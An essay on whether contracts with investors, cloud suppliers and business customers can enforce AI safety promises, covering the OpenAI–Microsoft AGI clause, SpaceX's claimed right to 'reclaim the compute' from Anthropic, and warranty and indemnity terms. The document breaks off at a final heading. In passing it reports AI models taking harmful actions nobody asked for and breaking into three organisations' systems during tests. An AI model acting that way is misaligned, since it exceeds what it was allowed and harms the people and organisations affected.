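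In December 2024 the news site The Information reported that Microsoft and OpenAI had agreed on a financial test for AGI the year before. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, reproduces the key passage. Under the test, OpenAI would reach AGI only when it had developed systems that could generate the maximum total profits its earliest investors were entitled to, about $100 billion. The Decoder noted that OpenAI did not expect its first annual profit until 2029.

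The leaked test concerned what the systems could earn in future, so accountants could not have settled it by adding up past profits, even though a sum of money looks easier to check than a comparison with human workers. According to Thurrott's *Microsoft, OpenAI Tied AGI Metric to Profits, Not Intelligence*, the clause favoured Microsoft because a company that was losing money might never trigger it.

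Some people saw the AGI clause as a safeguard. Fanatical Futurist (2025), a technology site, explains that unlimited access to OpenAI's technology could have concentrated too much power in Microsoft. The clause would have ended that access when it mattered most and left the technology with a non-profit board that had no duty to make money for shareholders. Such a clause is unusual because few investors accept a contract that gives them less as the company succeeds.

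The published terms did not, however, require OpenAI to test an AGI system, add safeguards or keep it off the market. They also gave OpenAI a reason to declare AGI early, since a declaration would free it from its largest investor. Microsoft, in turn, had a reason to dispute the declaration. The clause determined who would control and profit from AGI. It protected the public only if OpenAI's board was more careful than Microsoft and independent of it.

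The board's independence came into doubt in November 2023, when it dismissed Altman and he returned within days. According to Musk's lawyer, quoted in California Insider, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, confirmed in court that he had personally vetted and approved the non-profit's new directors. If this opponent's summary of the testimony is accurate, Microsoft had some influence over the people who could end its licence.

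### The Deployment Safety Board

Microsoft came closer to a safety right through the Deployment Safety Board, which it ran jointly with OpenAI. In a response to a British government request for AI safety policies, Microsoft (2023) said the companies had set up the board's processes in 2021 and agreed on capability thresholds. If a model crossed one, they would review it before they first released it or used it in other products. They had reviewed several models this way, including GPT-4.

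Like the example term, the board had a trigger and a review before release. The companies have not published its rules, so it is unclear whether the board could block a release or whether either company could sue if the other ignored the board.

In 2022 Microsoft reportedly tested GPT-4 quietly on people in India through its search engine, Bing, against OpenAI's advice and without the joint board's clearance. Madhyamam Online's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* relays these findings from an April 2026 *New Yorker* investigation. The *New York Times* had reported on the test in 2024. Microsoft first denied to the newspaper that it had used the model, then confirmed that it had and said the board had approved the test afterwards.

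Windows Central adds that Altman did not disclose the test at a meeting where he could have, and that OpenAI's lead counsel rejected the allegations. *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, described another attempt to avoid a review. She testified that Altman had wrongly told her that the company's lawyers had cleared a model to bypass an internal safety board. This was probably the same board.

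In the example, the bank watches the developer, but in India the investor, Microsoft, released the model early because it wanted to use GPT-4 in its own product. OpenAI depended on Microsoft for money and computing power, which made it awkward to object. If Microsoft's account is right, the board responded to the breach by waiving it. An investor that also sells the developer's models is therefore a poor choice to decide on waivers.

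### A panel to verify AGI

OpenAI needed Microsoft's agreement to restructure, and in October 2025 the companies announced new terms. Microsoft would hold about 27% of the for-profit company, a stake worth $135 billion. OpenAI promised to spend $250 billion on Microsoft's cloud service, Azure.

OpenAI says an independent panel of experts must now verify any declaration by the company that it has reached AGI. Microsoft keeps its licence to OpenAI's models and products until 2032, including models developed after AGI. Its access to OpenAI's confidential research methods ends when the panel verifies AGI or in 2030, whichever comes first.

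The panel resembles the outside evaluator in the example term, but it would have judged how capable a model was, not whether its safeguards worked. It was meant to settle a commercial question, and it protected Microsoft from a premature declaration of AGI. *Expert panel will determine AGI arrival in new Microsoft-OpenAI agreement* notes that the companies did not disclose who would serve on the panel or how they would choose the members. Even so, Microsoft had obtained an outside check on OpenAI's claims, because a lot of its own money depended on the answer.

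The announcement mentioned safety only once, in stating that the licence would cover models developed after AGI "with appropriate safety guardrails". OpenAI did not explain who had to provide the guardrails, who would judge them or what would happen if they were missing. The phrase most likely means that the guardrails would restrict how Microsoft used the models, in which case Microsoft made the promise and OpenAI held the right to enforce it. The terms also allowed OpenAI to publish the weights of models that met certain capability criteria. These criteria, which the companies did not publish, may have served to protect Microsoft's sales.

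Other terms gave OpenAI a financial incentive to reach AGI sooner, because it owed Microsoft a share of its revenue until the panel verified AGI. Field (2025) argued in *OpenAI has an AGI problem* that the deal put the company under a new level of pressure to reach it sooner.

### How the AGI clause ended

On 27 February 2026, OpenAI and Microsoft said in a joint statement that their contract's definition of AGI and the process for verifying it had not changed. On 27 April, they announced an amendment that made both irrelevant.

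Under the new terms (OpenAI, 2026), Microsoft keeps its licence to models and products until 2032, but OpenAI can also license them to others and sell its products through any cloud provider. Microsoft no longer shares revenue with OpenAI, while OpenAI keeps paying Microsoft a share of its revenue through 2030, "independent of OpenAI’s technology progress" and up to a total cap. The rate is 20% and the cap is undisclosed, according to Axios' *OpenAI loosens Microsoft ties as Musk trial begins* (2026). The announcement does not mention AGI and includes no term on safety, so it is unclear whether the promise of guardrails survived.

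The immediate reason for the change was OpenAI's plan to offer products on Amazon's cloud. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* cites a report that Microsoft feared this would violate the Azure contract. Altman and Nadella then negotiated the amendment personally. Foley (2026), in *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again*, writes that Microsoft hinted at disputing the Amazon deal but took no legal action. Microsoft settled for new terms, as most banks do when a borrower breaks a covenant.

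Microsoft had the leverage to ask for more. In a document for investors, OpenAI had warned that it relied on Microsoft for much of its financing and computing power, and that its business could suffer if Microsoft changed or ended the partnership. Mint's *OpenAI warns Microsoft could be a ‘risk factor’ in its business* reports that OpenAI called the warning a standard disclosure. The published amendments suggest that Microsoft used its position to secure revenue and access to the models.

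The public probably lost little when the AGI clause ended. The October terms had already given Microsoft a licence to the later models that the original clause would have withheld, and the amendment removed a reason to rush to declare AGI. But the clause had expressed OpenAI's mission in a contract since 2019, and the two companies could drop it as part of a commercial deal without anyone else's agreement. They could have dropped a real safety covenant just as easily, unless the contract had required an outside body's consent.

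### The approval right that California obtained

California's attorney general secured the strongest safety term in OpenAI's restructuring. The attorney general supervises charities in the state and could have challenged the plan in court. In an October 2025 memorandum with the California Attorney General (2025), OpenAI accepted conditions in return for a promise not to object. Its Safety and Security Committee, which oversees how the company develops and releases models, would belong to the non-profit. The company and the non-profit would also sign a contract giving the committee an effective right of approval.

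This comes closer to a safety covenant than anything Microsoft is known to have obtained. The counterparty is the non-profit, which owns about a quarter of the company and would also lose money if a release were delayed. The non-profit and the company have also shared most of their directors. However, the attorney general holds no shares in OpenAI and can act if OpenAI breaks the conditions. It would be harder for the non-profit and the company to drop the committee's powers quietly than it was for Microsoft and OpenAI to drop the AGI clause.

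### Investors' conditions on OpenAI's restructuring

Other investors attached conditions that put pressure on the non-profit's control. When OpenAI raised $6.6 billion in October 2024, the terms reportedly let investors turn their shares into debt if the company did not restructure within two years. In 2025 the Japanese company SoftBank agreed to lead an investment of $40 billion, but could cut this to $20 billion if OpenAI had not restructured by the end of the year.

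OpenAI originally planned to end the non-profit's control of the business, but it abandoned that part of the plan in May 2025 after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. The non-profit kept the power to appoint the company's directors. OpenAI completed the restructuring in October, and SoftBank paid the rest of the money in December.

SoftBank's condition was well designed for its purpose because it named a date and an event that anyone could verify, and SoftBank still held the money as the date approached. A safety-minded investor could use the same structure, for example by paying half of its investment only after the evaluator confirmed the safeguards on the developer's next model. Nothing in SoftBank's announcement suggests that it asked for such a condition.

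### Payments tied to milestones

Some of the largest recent investments are also paid in stages. Amazon's $50 billion commitment to OpenAI, announced in February 2026, starts with $15 billion, and the other $35 billion follows when OpenAI meets certain conditions. The companies did not publish the conditions, but earlier press reports mentioned a public offering or the achievement of AGI.

In April 2026 Amazon agreed to invest $5 billion in Anthropic immediately and up to $20 billion more if Anthropic reached commercial milestones. Google reportedly promised Anthropic $10 billion immediately and another $30 billion if Anthropic met performance targets.

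A developer that holds a model back for a month of testing could miss a sales target and lose the next payment. These contracts may therefore make caution more expensive even if they do not mention safety. The added cost depends on the size of the targets and the deadlines, which are not public. An investor could reduce the pressure by extending a deadline whenever the evaluator caused the delay. This would cost the investor little and be much easier to negotiate than a right to block the release.

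### Loans, bonds and long-term purchases

AI developers now borrow from many of the institutions that lend to other large companies. OpenAI arranged a $4 billion credit line with nine banks in October 2024, and Anthropic arranged a $2.5 billion line in May 2025. xAI borrowed $5 billion in 2025 and agreed to pay about 12.5% interest on part of it. Public descriptions of these loans give the amounts, the lenders and some of the interest rates, but don't mention a safety covenant. Banks rarely publish a private company's credit agreement, so the loans could include one without outsiders knowing.

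*Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi's commentary on the company's prospectus, reports that Anthropic's bonds are rated BB+, one notch below investment grade. Investors usually demand covenants from companies with this rating, but these typically limit debt, dividends and asset sales. A lender would also find it hard to insist on broader covenants, because Anthropic had about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments by 30 June 2026 and could repay the $2 billion loan in the example at any time.

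Anthropic's purchase contracts put more pressure on it than its debts do. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* reports $900.9 billion in long-term purchase commitments and leases, mostly for computing power. About half is due by the end of 2030, or roughly $100 billion a year, while Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion. Most of the cloud contracts cannot be cancelled, and Anthropic owes Google, Amazon and Microsoft a total of $252 billion whether or not it uses the machines.

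A pause in releases would reduce Anthropic's revenue but not these payments, so the suppliers' contracts can make a pause costly without forbidding it. Anthropic's cash would easily cover a short delay, but a pause of a year or more would be a serious financial problem.

Several of Anthropic's suppliers are also investors. Sostav's *Amazon и Google получат почти 30% Anthropic после IPO*, a Russian-language report, lists Google, Nvidia, Microsoft, AMD, Broadcom, Micron and TSMC Partners as buyers of $26 billion in shares in a private sale alongside the public offering. A supplier that owns shares earns money from Anthropic's growth both as a shareholder and as a seller of chips or computing power, so it would lose money in both roles if it enforced a safety promise that slowed Anthropic down.

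### What shareholders can enforce

Under the terms in Anthropic's prospectus, its largest investors have little say over safety. After the offering, Amazon would own 14.7% of the company and Google 13.7%, but their shares carry no votes until they are sold. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* reports that the seven founders control 50.1% of the votes on general matters through a single special share, while the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority of the board. The founders and employees can together overrule the Trust, according to thezvi. This structure makes it harder for investors to push for faster releases, but it also means that if the founders decided to weaken a safety policy, the other shareholders could not outvote them.

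Anthropic's prospectus contains an unusual number of warnings. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company tells investors its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) shows that the section on risks is about 69,800 words long, more than four times the length of the one in Meta's prospectus. The first risk listed is that Anthropic's models have taken harmful actions nobody asked for and may do so again.

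Such a warning does not commit Anthropic to preventing the harm. Under American securities law, investors can sue if a prospectus contains a materially false statement or leaves out something important. Candid warnings make such a lawsuit harder to win, because investors cannot easily claim that Anthropic hid a risk it described at length. Investors could still sue over a specific false claim about its tests or safeguards, but they could recover only their own losses.

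Shareholders in Anthropic and in OpenAI's for-profit company also have a right that is closer to a safety covenant. Both companies are Delaware public benefit corporations, so their directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people the company affects and a public purpose named in its charter. Shareholders can sue to enforce this duty if they own at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, at least 2% or $2 million worth, whichever is less.

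A stock market listing therefore makes it much easier for shareholders to qualify to sue. At the $1.4 trillion valuation that Anthropic is seeking, a 2% stake would cost $28 billion, but a charity or a wealthy individual could afford a $2 million stake. A shareholder who cared about safety could then bring a case that a bank or a large investor would not.

The case would be hard to win. Delaware law protects directors who make an informed decision without a conflict of interest, unless no person of ordinary, sound judgement would approve it. A court might act against a board that ignored a known danger altogether, but it would be unlikely to overrule a board that read the evaluator's report, weighed the risk and released the model anyway. The duty to balance interests is too loose to replace a covenant that forbids release before confirmation.

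Public offerings may also reveal some of the contracts that are still secret. *OpenAI files SEC paperwork to go public* (Bonifacic, 2026) reports that OpenAI submitted its own paperwork to the SEC in June 2026. A company that goes public must attach its most important contracts to its prospectus, so an OpenAI offering could reveal more of the agreement with Microsoft, including any remaining term on guardrails, and the conditions on Amazon's $35 billion. But SEC rules let a company black out passages that are not material and that it treats as confidential, so a minor safety term could remain hidden.

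## Suppliers of computing power as enforcers

A supplier of computing power can stop a developer's model from running. Developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of the chips on which they train their models and run them for customers. The owner of a data centre can cut off access without going to court, and the developer then has to do without those chips while it sues. By contrast, if a bank calls in a loan, the developer can keep selling its model while the two sides argue.

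A supplier's threat to cut off computing power is weaker against a developer with several suppliers. Anthropic buys from Google, Amazon, Microsoft and SpaceX, among others, and could move some of its work if one of them cut it off. But large clusters of advanced chips are scarce, so it would struggle to replace a major supplier quickly.

### What cloud contracts allow

Cloud contracts usually include an acceptable-use policy, which sets out what customers may do with the supplier's machines. Typical policies ban illegal activity, attacks on other computers and content that incites violence.

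A supplier can respond to a violation by suspending the service or terminating the contract. Under the standard terms of Amazon Web Services (AWS), the largest cloud provider, AWS can suspend service as soon as it gives notice, and the customer still owes its fees. AWS normally gives the customer 30 days to fix an ordinary breach before it terminates the contract. Some contracts also let either side end the contract for any reason after a notice period. But large AI developers negotiate their own terms and keep most of them secret.

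In the running example, the supplier could forbid the developer from running any model above the cyber threshold until the evaluator confirmed the model's safeguards. If the developer released the model anyway, the supplier could suspend service without having to prove a loss.

### What a provider can see of a training run

Lennart Heim and colleagues made the main case for using cloud providers to oversee AI development in *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024). They proposed that providers secure their customers' models against theft, keep records, verify what large customers are doing and enforce rules by restricting access. Few companies own clusters large enough to train the most capable models, so a government could reach many developers through a handful of providers.

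Heim and colleagues argue that providers can learn two useful facts without reading a customer's data: how much computing power a job uses, and whether the job is training a model or running a finished one. The first is simple arithmetic. Suppose a developer rents 100,000 chips, each capable of about 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, and runs them for 90 days (7.8 million seconds) at 40% of their maximum speed:

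100,000 × 10<sup>15</sup> × 0.4 × 7,800,000 ≈ 3 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations

That is three times the level at which an American executive order of October 2023 required developers to report a model to the government.

A provider can tell training from other work by looking at how the chips communicate. In a traditional training run, thousands of chips exchange data in a regular rhythm for weeks. When a model answers customers' questions, smaller groups of chips work separately, and the load rises and falls with demand. The difference has become less clear because developers now also train models by having them attempt many tasks, which involves much the same computation as serving customers.

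A provider normally can't see the training data, the code or the model's weights, and developers would object if it could, especially when the provider sells competing models. It also can't tell from the number of operations whether a model is good at breaking into computer systems. It would therefore rely on the evaluator to report that a model had crossed the threshold or that the safeguards had failed.

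A computing provider could help an auditor catch a developer that hid a model from its evaluator. The provider's billing records would include every large training run on its machines, and the developer could not alter those records, though it could alter its own. If the developer used several providers, the auditor would need records from all of them.

### Rules that governments proposed and dropped

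Heim and colleagues expected providers to act under government rules. A provider bound by the same rules as its competitors would not lose customers by enforcing them, a protection that a private contract cannot offer.

Governments have since retreated from the idea. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed that American cloud providers verify the identity of foreign customers and report any that trained large models that could be used for malicious cyber activity. The department had still not adopted the rule a year later, when President Trump revoked the executive order behind the reporting requirement. A California bill, SB 1047, would have required operators of large clusters to check customers who bought enough computing power to train a model covered by the bill, and to be able to shut off those customers' computing power promptly. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September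 2024, and the law on advanced AI that he signed in 2025 does not include these requirements.

### The SpaceX–Anthropic contracts

Elon Musk made the best-known claim that a supplier can cut off an AI developer for safety reasons. On 6 May 2026 Anthropic announced that it would use all the capacity of Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis with more than 220,000 Nvidia chips. Musk's AI company, xAI, had built the data centre to train its own model, Grok, and had since become part of his rocket company, SpaceX.

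Musk, who had called Anthropic's AI "misanthropic and evil" in February, now wrote that he had spent much of the previous week with senior members of its team and was impressed. He added that SpaceX would supply computing power to AI companies that took the right steps to make their technology good for humanity, but reserved the right to "reclaim the compute" if their AI "engages in actions that harm humanity". *Notes on the xAI/Anthropic data center deal* (Willison, 2026) reproduces the posts.

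The formal announcement did not mention this right. Roytburg (2026), in the Fortune article *Elon Musk called Anthropic ‘evil’ 3 months ago*, reports that it was unclear whether the contract did. This matters because a post by one party does not normally add a term to a signed contract.

SpaceX was preparing to sell shares to the public, so its filings include some of the commercial terms. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) gives the price and the right to exit disclosed in the first public filing. The terms changed, or at least became clearer, over the next five months.

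| Date in 2026 | Source of the terms | Price | When either side could leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 May | SpaceX's first public filing | $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, less in May and June | On 90 days' notice |
| 28 May | Musk's posts | Not stated | After 180 days, on 90 days' notice |
| 1 June | SpaceX's amended filing | $1.25 billion a month | On 90 days' notice, after an initial three months |
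| 26 October | Anthropic's filing | About $3.1 billion a month at full capacity, up to $120.5 billion in total | On 90 days' notice, after January 2027 for one agreement and March 2027 for the other |

Taken literally, Musk's description would have meant a minimum of about nine months. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Mocks Anthropic With Chilling AI Warning* reconciles it with the June filing by adding the 90 days' notice to the initial three months, for a total of six. Musk said SpaceX had asked for the short term. According to The Next Web's *Musk walks back the Anthropic Colossus deal to a six-month lease*, his reason was commercial: SpaceX might need the machines back if computing power became very scarce.

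The exit right also helped keep the contracts secret. *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), a financial newsletter, reports that the SEC asked SpaceX on 29 May how it had considered filing them as exhibits. A company must file even an ordinary commercial contract that its business substantially depends on. SpaceX replied that it did not depend on these contracts, because either side could leave on 90 days' notice and it could easily rent the machines to someone else or use them for its own models. It did not file them, so outsiders still cannot check whether they include a right to reclaim the machines on safety grounds.

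If SpaceX's reply is right, enforcing a safety term would cost it less than it would cost most suppliers. But one customer, which Bloomberg has identified as Anthropic, provided 34.5% of its revenue in the third quarter, or about $5 billion. *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that renting out computing power now brings in more than half of the company's revenue. SpaceX may also have less use for Colossus 1 than it told the SEC. It had trouble connecting the site to its other data centres, partly because the chips did not match, according to a Bloomberg report cited in *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026).

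### The right to "reclaim the compute" as a safety clause

Musk's posts do not define harm to humanity. The phrase could cover a single criminal using Claude to rob a hospital, or it could cover only a catastrophe. It also seems to apply only after the AI has acted, whereas the example term is meant to stop a dangerous model before it does damage.

The posts also name no evaluator or arbitrator. Willison presumes that Musk would decide what counts as harm, and calls this a new kind of supply risk for Anthropic. Musk controls a competing developer, and SpaceX trains Grok at a neighbouring data centre that also supplies Anthropic. He could reclaim the machines for Grok, or because Anthropic was about to launch a better product, and give safety as the reason. Even a sincere decision would be hard to predict. Gene Munster, an investor who put the chance of the deal lasting two years at 80%, told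 Fortune that the wording mattered less than "who's running the provision".

If the contract contains the phrase, Anthropic could challenge a shutdown in court, and SpaceX would owe damages if it had misread its rights. Without the phrase, SpaceX would have to wait until it could give notice, and then another 90 days. Notice requires no reason, so a safety clause would mainly make a shutdown faster. That matters because a developer could otherwise release a model and sell it for three months before the machines were shut off.

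There is no public sign that SpaceX has used the right. An obvious occasion came on 30 July 2026, when Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of three organisations during badly configured tests. Under the terms filed in June, SpaceX could not give ordinary notice until about August, so reclaiming the machines would have been its only quick way out. But few people would call these incidents harm to humanity, and SpaceX's inaction does not prove it would ignore something worse.

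Between May and October, SpaceX and Anthropic raised the monthly price to about two and a half times the original figure and moved the first date for notice from August to January 2027. SpaceX thus gave up some of its freedom to leave in return for a much larger contract. Musk said on 18 November that Anthropic would probably want another 10 gigawatts of capacity, according to IBTimes UK's *SpaceX in Mad Dash to Finish New Data Centres*. SpaceX's total capacity at the end of September was 1.7 gigawatts.

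### When providers did cut off a customer

AWS stopped hosting Parler, a social network popular with supporters of Donald Trump, on 10 January 2021, four days after the attack on the US Capitol. AWS had been sending Parler examples of posts encouraging violence since November, and it concluded that Parler could not reliably remove such posts. Parler sued the next day and argued that it was entitled to 30 days to fix the problem. Judge Barbara Rothstein refused to order AWS to restore the service. The contract allowed immediate suspension, and Parler had not denied breaching the acceptable-use policy.

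Parler reportedly paid AWS about $300,000 a month, less than 0.01% of AWS's revenue. Dropping Parler therefore cost AWS almost nothing, while keeping it would have exposed AWS to public anger. Parler was offline for about five weeks before it returned with another host.

On 25 September 2025, Microsoft announced that it had disabled some of the storage and AI services used by a more important customer, a unit of Israel's defence ministry. The Guardian, +972 Magazine and Local Call had reported in August that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was storing a huge number of recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft's terms forbid the mass surveillance of civilians, and the company had hired outside lawyers to investigate.

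Microsoft said it had not read the customer's data. Its business records, such as accounts and emails, were enough to support parts of the newspapers' report. This is encouraging for a safety covenant, since a provider may be able to confirm a breach from records it already holds. But Microsoft had not acted on those records before the newspapers published. In May, after an earlier review, it had said it had found no evidence that its technology had been used to harm people in Gaza.

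Microsoft did not publish the value of the services it withdrew, but the loss was probably small, because it kept its other work for the Israeli military and had annual revenue of about $282 billion. Employees had also been protesting against the contracts for months. The unit reportedly began moving its data elsewhere within days of the August article, before Microsoft withdrew the services.

AWS and Microsoft both acted after a public scandal, against customers that brought in little of their revenue. Neither case is good evidence that SpaceX would cut off a customer that provides a third of its revenue, or that any provider would cut off a developer over a missed test that nobody outside the developer knew about.

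### Terms that would make a supplier more likely to act

The supplier's loss of income depends on how the contract treats payments during a suspension. Much of what Anthropic owes Google, Amazon and Microsoft is due whether or not it uses the machines. If the developer also had to keep paying during a suspension that the evaluator's finding justified, the supplier would lose little by suspending service. It might profit by renting the idle machines to others, so the contract should credit that income to the developer. The contract should also bar a supplier that competes with the developer from using the idle machines for its own models.

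The supplier should have to suspend service when the evaluator finds a breach, because a supplier with a choice could ignore the breach or use it to bargain. The suspension should cover only the unconfirmed model, since hospitals and other customers may rely on the developer's older ones. The supplier can't easily tell which model is running on which machines, so the developer would have to keep each model in a separate account and let an auditor check.

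The same term would have to appear in the developer's contracts with all its large suppliers, and the evaluator would have to notify them all at the same time. Otherwise the developer could copy the model's weights to another data centre and keep selling the model from there.

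## Business customers: audit rights, warranties and indemnities

A large AI developer sells to many thousands of businesses, most of which accept its standard contract with a click. A customer that wanted to hold the developer to a safety promise could ask for an audit right, which would give it information; a warranty, which would make the developer liable if a stated fact were untrue; or an indemnity, which would require the developer to pay for claims that others bring against the customer. Standard contracts already contain some of these terms, but mainly to protect data, intellectual property and service quality.

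### What the standard contracts promise

Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* provide its models "as is", without a promise that they will be accurate or always available. In its May 2025 services agreement, OpenAI goes slightly further and promises that the service will match its documentation. A newer version, dated 1 January 2026, kept the main limits on damages, according to ConductAtlas' *OpenAI Business Terms*, an entry on a website that tracks companies' contracts. The table compares Anthropic's terms with OpenAI's 2025 text.

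| Term | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Warranty of quality | None | The service matches its documentation in all material respects |
| Limit on damages | Fees paid in the previous 12 months, and no lost profits | The same, with exceptions such as gross negligence |
| Indemnity | Intellectual property claims | Intellectual property claims |
| Audit | None in the main terms | A copy of the latest security audit, once a year on request |
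| Notice of changes to the service | None in the main terms | If an update materially reduces functionality |
| Customer's right to leave | At any time | After an uncorrected breach, or soon after a material cut in functionality or security |

Neither developer promises in these terms to test a model for dangerous capabilities or to delay a release. OpenAI's duty to announce changes that reduce the service's functionality may discourage caution, because withdrawing a dangerous model might count as such a change, and customers could then leave. The term would not require notice of a new model that is better at breaking into computers, since that does not reduce functionality.

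The main terms also require customers to tell the developer if someone breaks into their accounts, but do not require the developer to report its own security incidents. European data protection law partly fills this gap. A supplier that processes personal data for a customer must report breaches of that data without undue delay and let the customer audit how it handles the data. A thief who copied a model's weights might take no personal data, so the duty to report would not necessarily apply.

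Microsoft and Google focus on similar concerns. Two partners at the law firm Goodwin report in an article for the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, that both companies offer paying customers indemnities for intellectual property claims. Microsoft also promises customers of its paid Azure OpenAI service that it will not use their prompts to improve the models or make the prompts available to OpenAI.

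### What a customer could recover

Suppose a logistics company pays OpenAI $50,000 a month, or $600,000 a year. It uses a model to run an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks on its own. The agent deletes the company's delivery schedules, and the company spends $3 million on repairs and loses $9 million in profits.

The company would first have to prove that OpenAI broke the contract, for instance because the service did not match its documentation. The contract normally excludes lost profits, which leaves $3 million. The cap then reduces this to the $600,000 the company paid in the previous 12 months, which is 5% of its total loss. A company that had been a customer for only four months could recover at most $200,000.

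Neither limit applies if OpenAI was grossly negligent or acted wilfully. If it only failed to follow its promised security measures, the customer could also claim lost profits, but the $600,000 cap would still apply. Anthropic's terms would set the same cap and make no express exception for gross negligence. California law governs Anthropic's terms for most customers outside Europe, and it does not let a company limit its liability for wilful injury.

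The caps would also apply to a broken safety warranty unless the parties exempted it. But a customer would often have no loss to claim after a forbidden release, for the same reason as the bank in the running example.

### Who pays when outsiders sue

An indemnity can be worth much more, because neither Anthropic's nor OpenAI's liability cap applies to its indemnities. If a publisher sues a customer over text that Claude wrote, Anthropic may have to pay far more than the customer has ever paid in fees. Under OpenAI's *Service Terms*, its indemnity for enterprise customers also covers claims about outputs. According to ConductAtlas, this protection can lapse if a customer disables safety features, so a copyright term already gives customers a reason to leave those features on.

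For physical damage or cyberattacks, the standard indemnities protect the developer instead. If the logistics company's agent damages another firm's computers and that firm sues OpenAI, the logistics company may have to cover OpenAI's costs, because the claim concerns an application the customer built. Anthropic's customers must cover claims arising from breaches of its usage policy.

A safety indemnity could reverse this for models that the developer released without the evaluator's confirmation. If such a model harmed an outsider who then sued the customer, the developer would pay. This is one of the few ways a private contract could make the developer bear some of the public's losses, but it would work only if the customer was legally liable. If criminals used the model to attack a hospital, the hospital would usually have no claim against the developer's other customers, so the developer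 would owe nothing under the indemnity.

### Turning a safety framework into a warranty

Anthropic's commercial terms do not list its published Responsible Scaling Policy among the documents that form part of the contract, and another clause states that the contract is the parties' entire understanding. A customer that relied on the policy would therefore struggle to claim that Anthropic breached the contract by breaking the policy.

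Anthropic promises business customers that it will comply with all laws that apply to providing its services, which might help them hold it to its safety framework. California's 2025 law on advanced AI requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, so a developer that ignored its framework could break both the law and this kind of promise. Anthropic would probably reply that the law governs how it develops models, while the promise concerns the service it sells. A developer can also rewrite its framework, provided it publishes the changes and its reasons.

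Anthropic also warrants that performing the contract "will not violate any of its corporate rules". Read literally, this could include its safety policy, so supplying a model that the policy forbids would breach the warranty. A court would more likely take the phrase to mean bylaws and similar documents, since lawyers use this kind of warranty to confirm that a company has the authority to sign.

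A direct warranty would avoid these arguments. The developer could promise that every model it supplies has met the safety framework as it stood on a named date, and that later changes to the framework will count only if the evaluator agrees that they do not weaken it. Some buyers already ask for something similar. The Goodwin partners describe AI addenda (extra terms attached to ordinary contracts) in which a customer may ask the vendor to confirm that it has a risk management framework and to report any problem that affects the system's safety. They do not say how many vendors agree.

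Such a warranty would be valuable mainly because it would give the customer a right to end the contract. Under OpenAI's agreement, a customer that has promised to spend a minimum amount generally still owes the rest if the contract ends early, unless the customer ended it for cause. A serious breach of a safety warranty would count as cause if OpenAI failed to correct it within 30 days. The warranty is meant to get the developer to obtain the evaluator's confirmation or withdraw the model, and the developer could do either in that time.

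### Model clauses written for the EU AI Act

Lawyers have begun to draft clauses that mention a model's capabilities. The Society for Computers & Law's *EU AI Act Contractual Clauses*, a British collection that reflects the law as of October 2024, includes a warranty that a model does not have "high impact capabilities". An alternative warranty is that training the model took no more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more operations than that has such capabilities, and it imposes extra duties on the model's developer.

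A customer could use this clause to avoid the most powerful models, but not to make them safer. The 90-day training run in the previous section used about 3 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations, 30 times the threshold, so its developer could not truthfully give the warranty. The warranty also covers the model only as of the date of the agreement. Other clauses in the collection deal with serious incidents, later changes in a model's classification, and systemic risk, the Act's term for large-scale harm from the most capable models.

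Another clause would give the customer the reasons for the classification and details of the computing power used for training. This is close to a safety audit right, and it would take the developer little work because every customer could receive the same document. The drafters suggest that customers might also want an indemnity in case the European Commission disagrees with the developer's classification, but admit it is hard to see what the customer would have lost.

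One option in the collection could work against safety. If the parties agree that the product does not involve a general-purpose model, with or without systemic risk, the clause bars both from suggesting otherwise to outsiders, with an optional exception for disclosures required by law. A customer that later doubted the classification might breach the contract by sharing that doubt with a safety researcher. A safety-minded customer should delete the clause, or at least insist on the right to speak to regulators and the evaluator.

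The National Venture Capital Association, an American trade body, takes a narrower approach in its model investment contract. According to the Goodwin partners, companies confirm in the October 2024 edition that their use of generative AI has not exposed confidential data or endangered their ownership of valuable work.

### Audit rights required by regulators

OpenAI's yearly audit report covers the security of its services, and customers must keep it confidential. If the report revealed a serious weakness, a customer could not normally warn the public. An audit right is therefore of limited use for safety unless the contract also states what the auditor must examine and whom the customer may tell.

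Regulators can require audit rights that customers might not win on their own. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act has applied to banks, insurers and other financial firms since January 2025. When one of these firms relies on an outside technology provider for a critical or important function, the contract must give the firm, its appointed auditor and its regulator unrestricted rights to inspect the provider. Several firms may share an audit. A provider that refuses this clause to one bank will lose the others too, because they all need it.

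These audits are meant to keep the financial system running. A bank that uses a model to detect fraud could ask whether the service is secure and what would happen if it failed, but would have less reason to ask whether the model could help criminals attack a hospital. A bank that uses the same model only to draft advertisements might have no audit right under the Act, because drafting them is unlikely to count as a critical function.

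Many companies buy models through a cloud provider or software company. The British clauses were drafted in the expectation that a reseller will pass on only the promises the original developer made to it. A bank might therefore have a full right to inspect its cloud provider but not the company that trained the model. The reseller's contract with the developer would need the same audit right.

### When customers pay for safety

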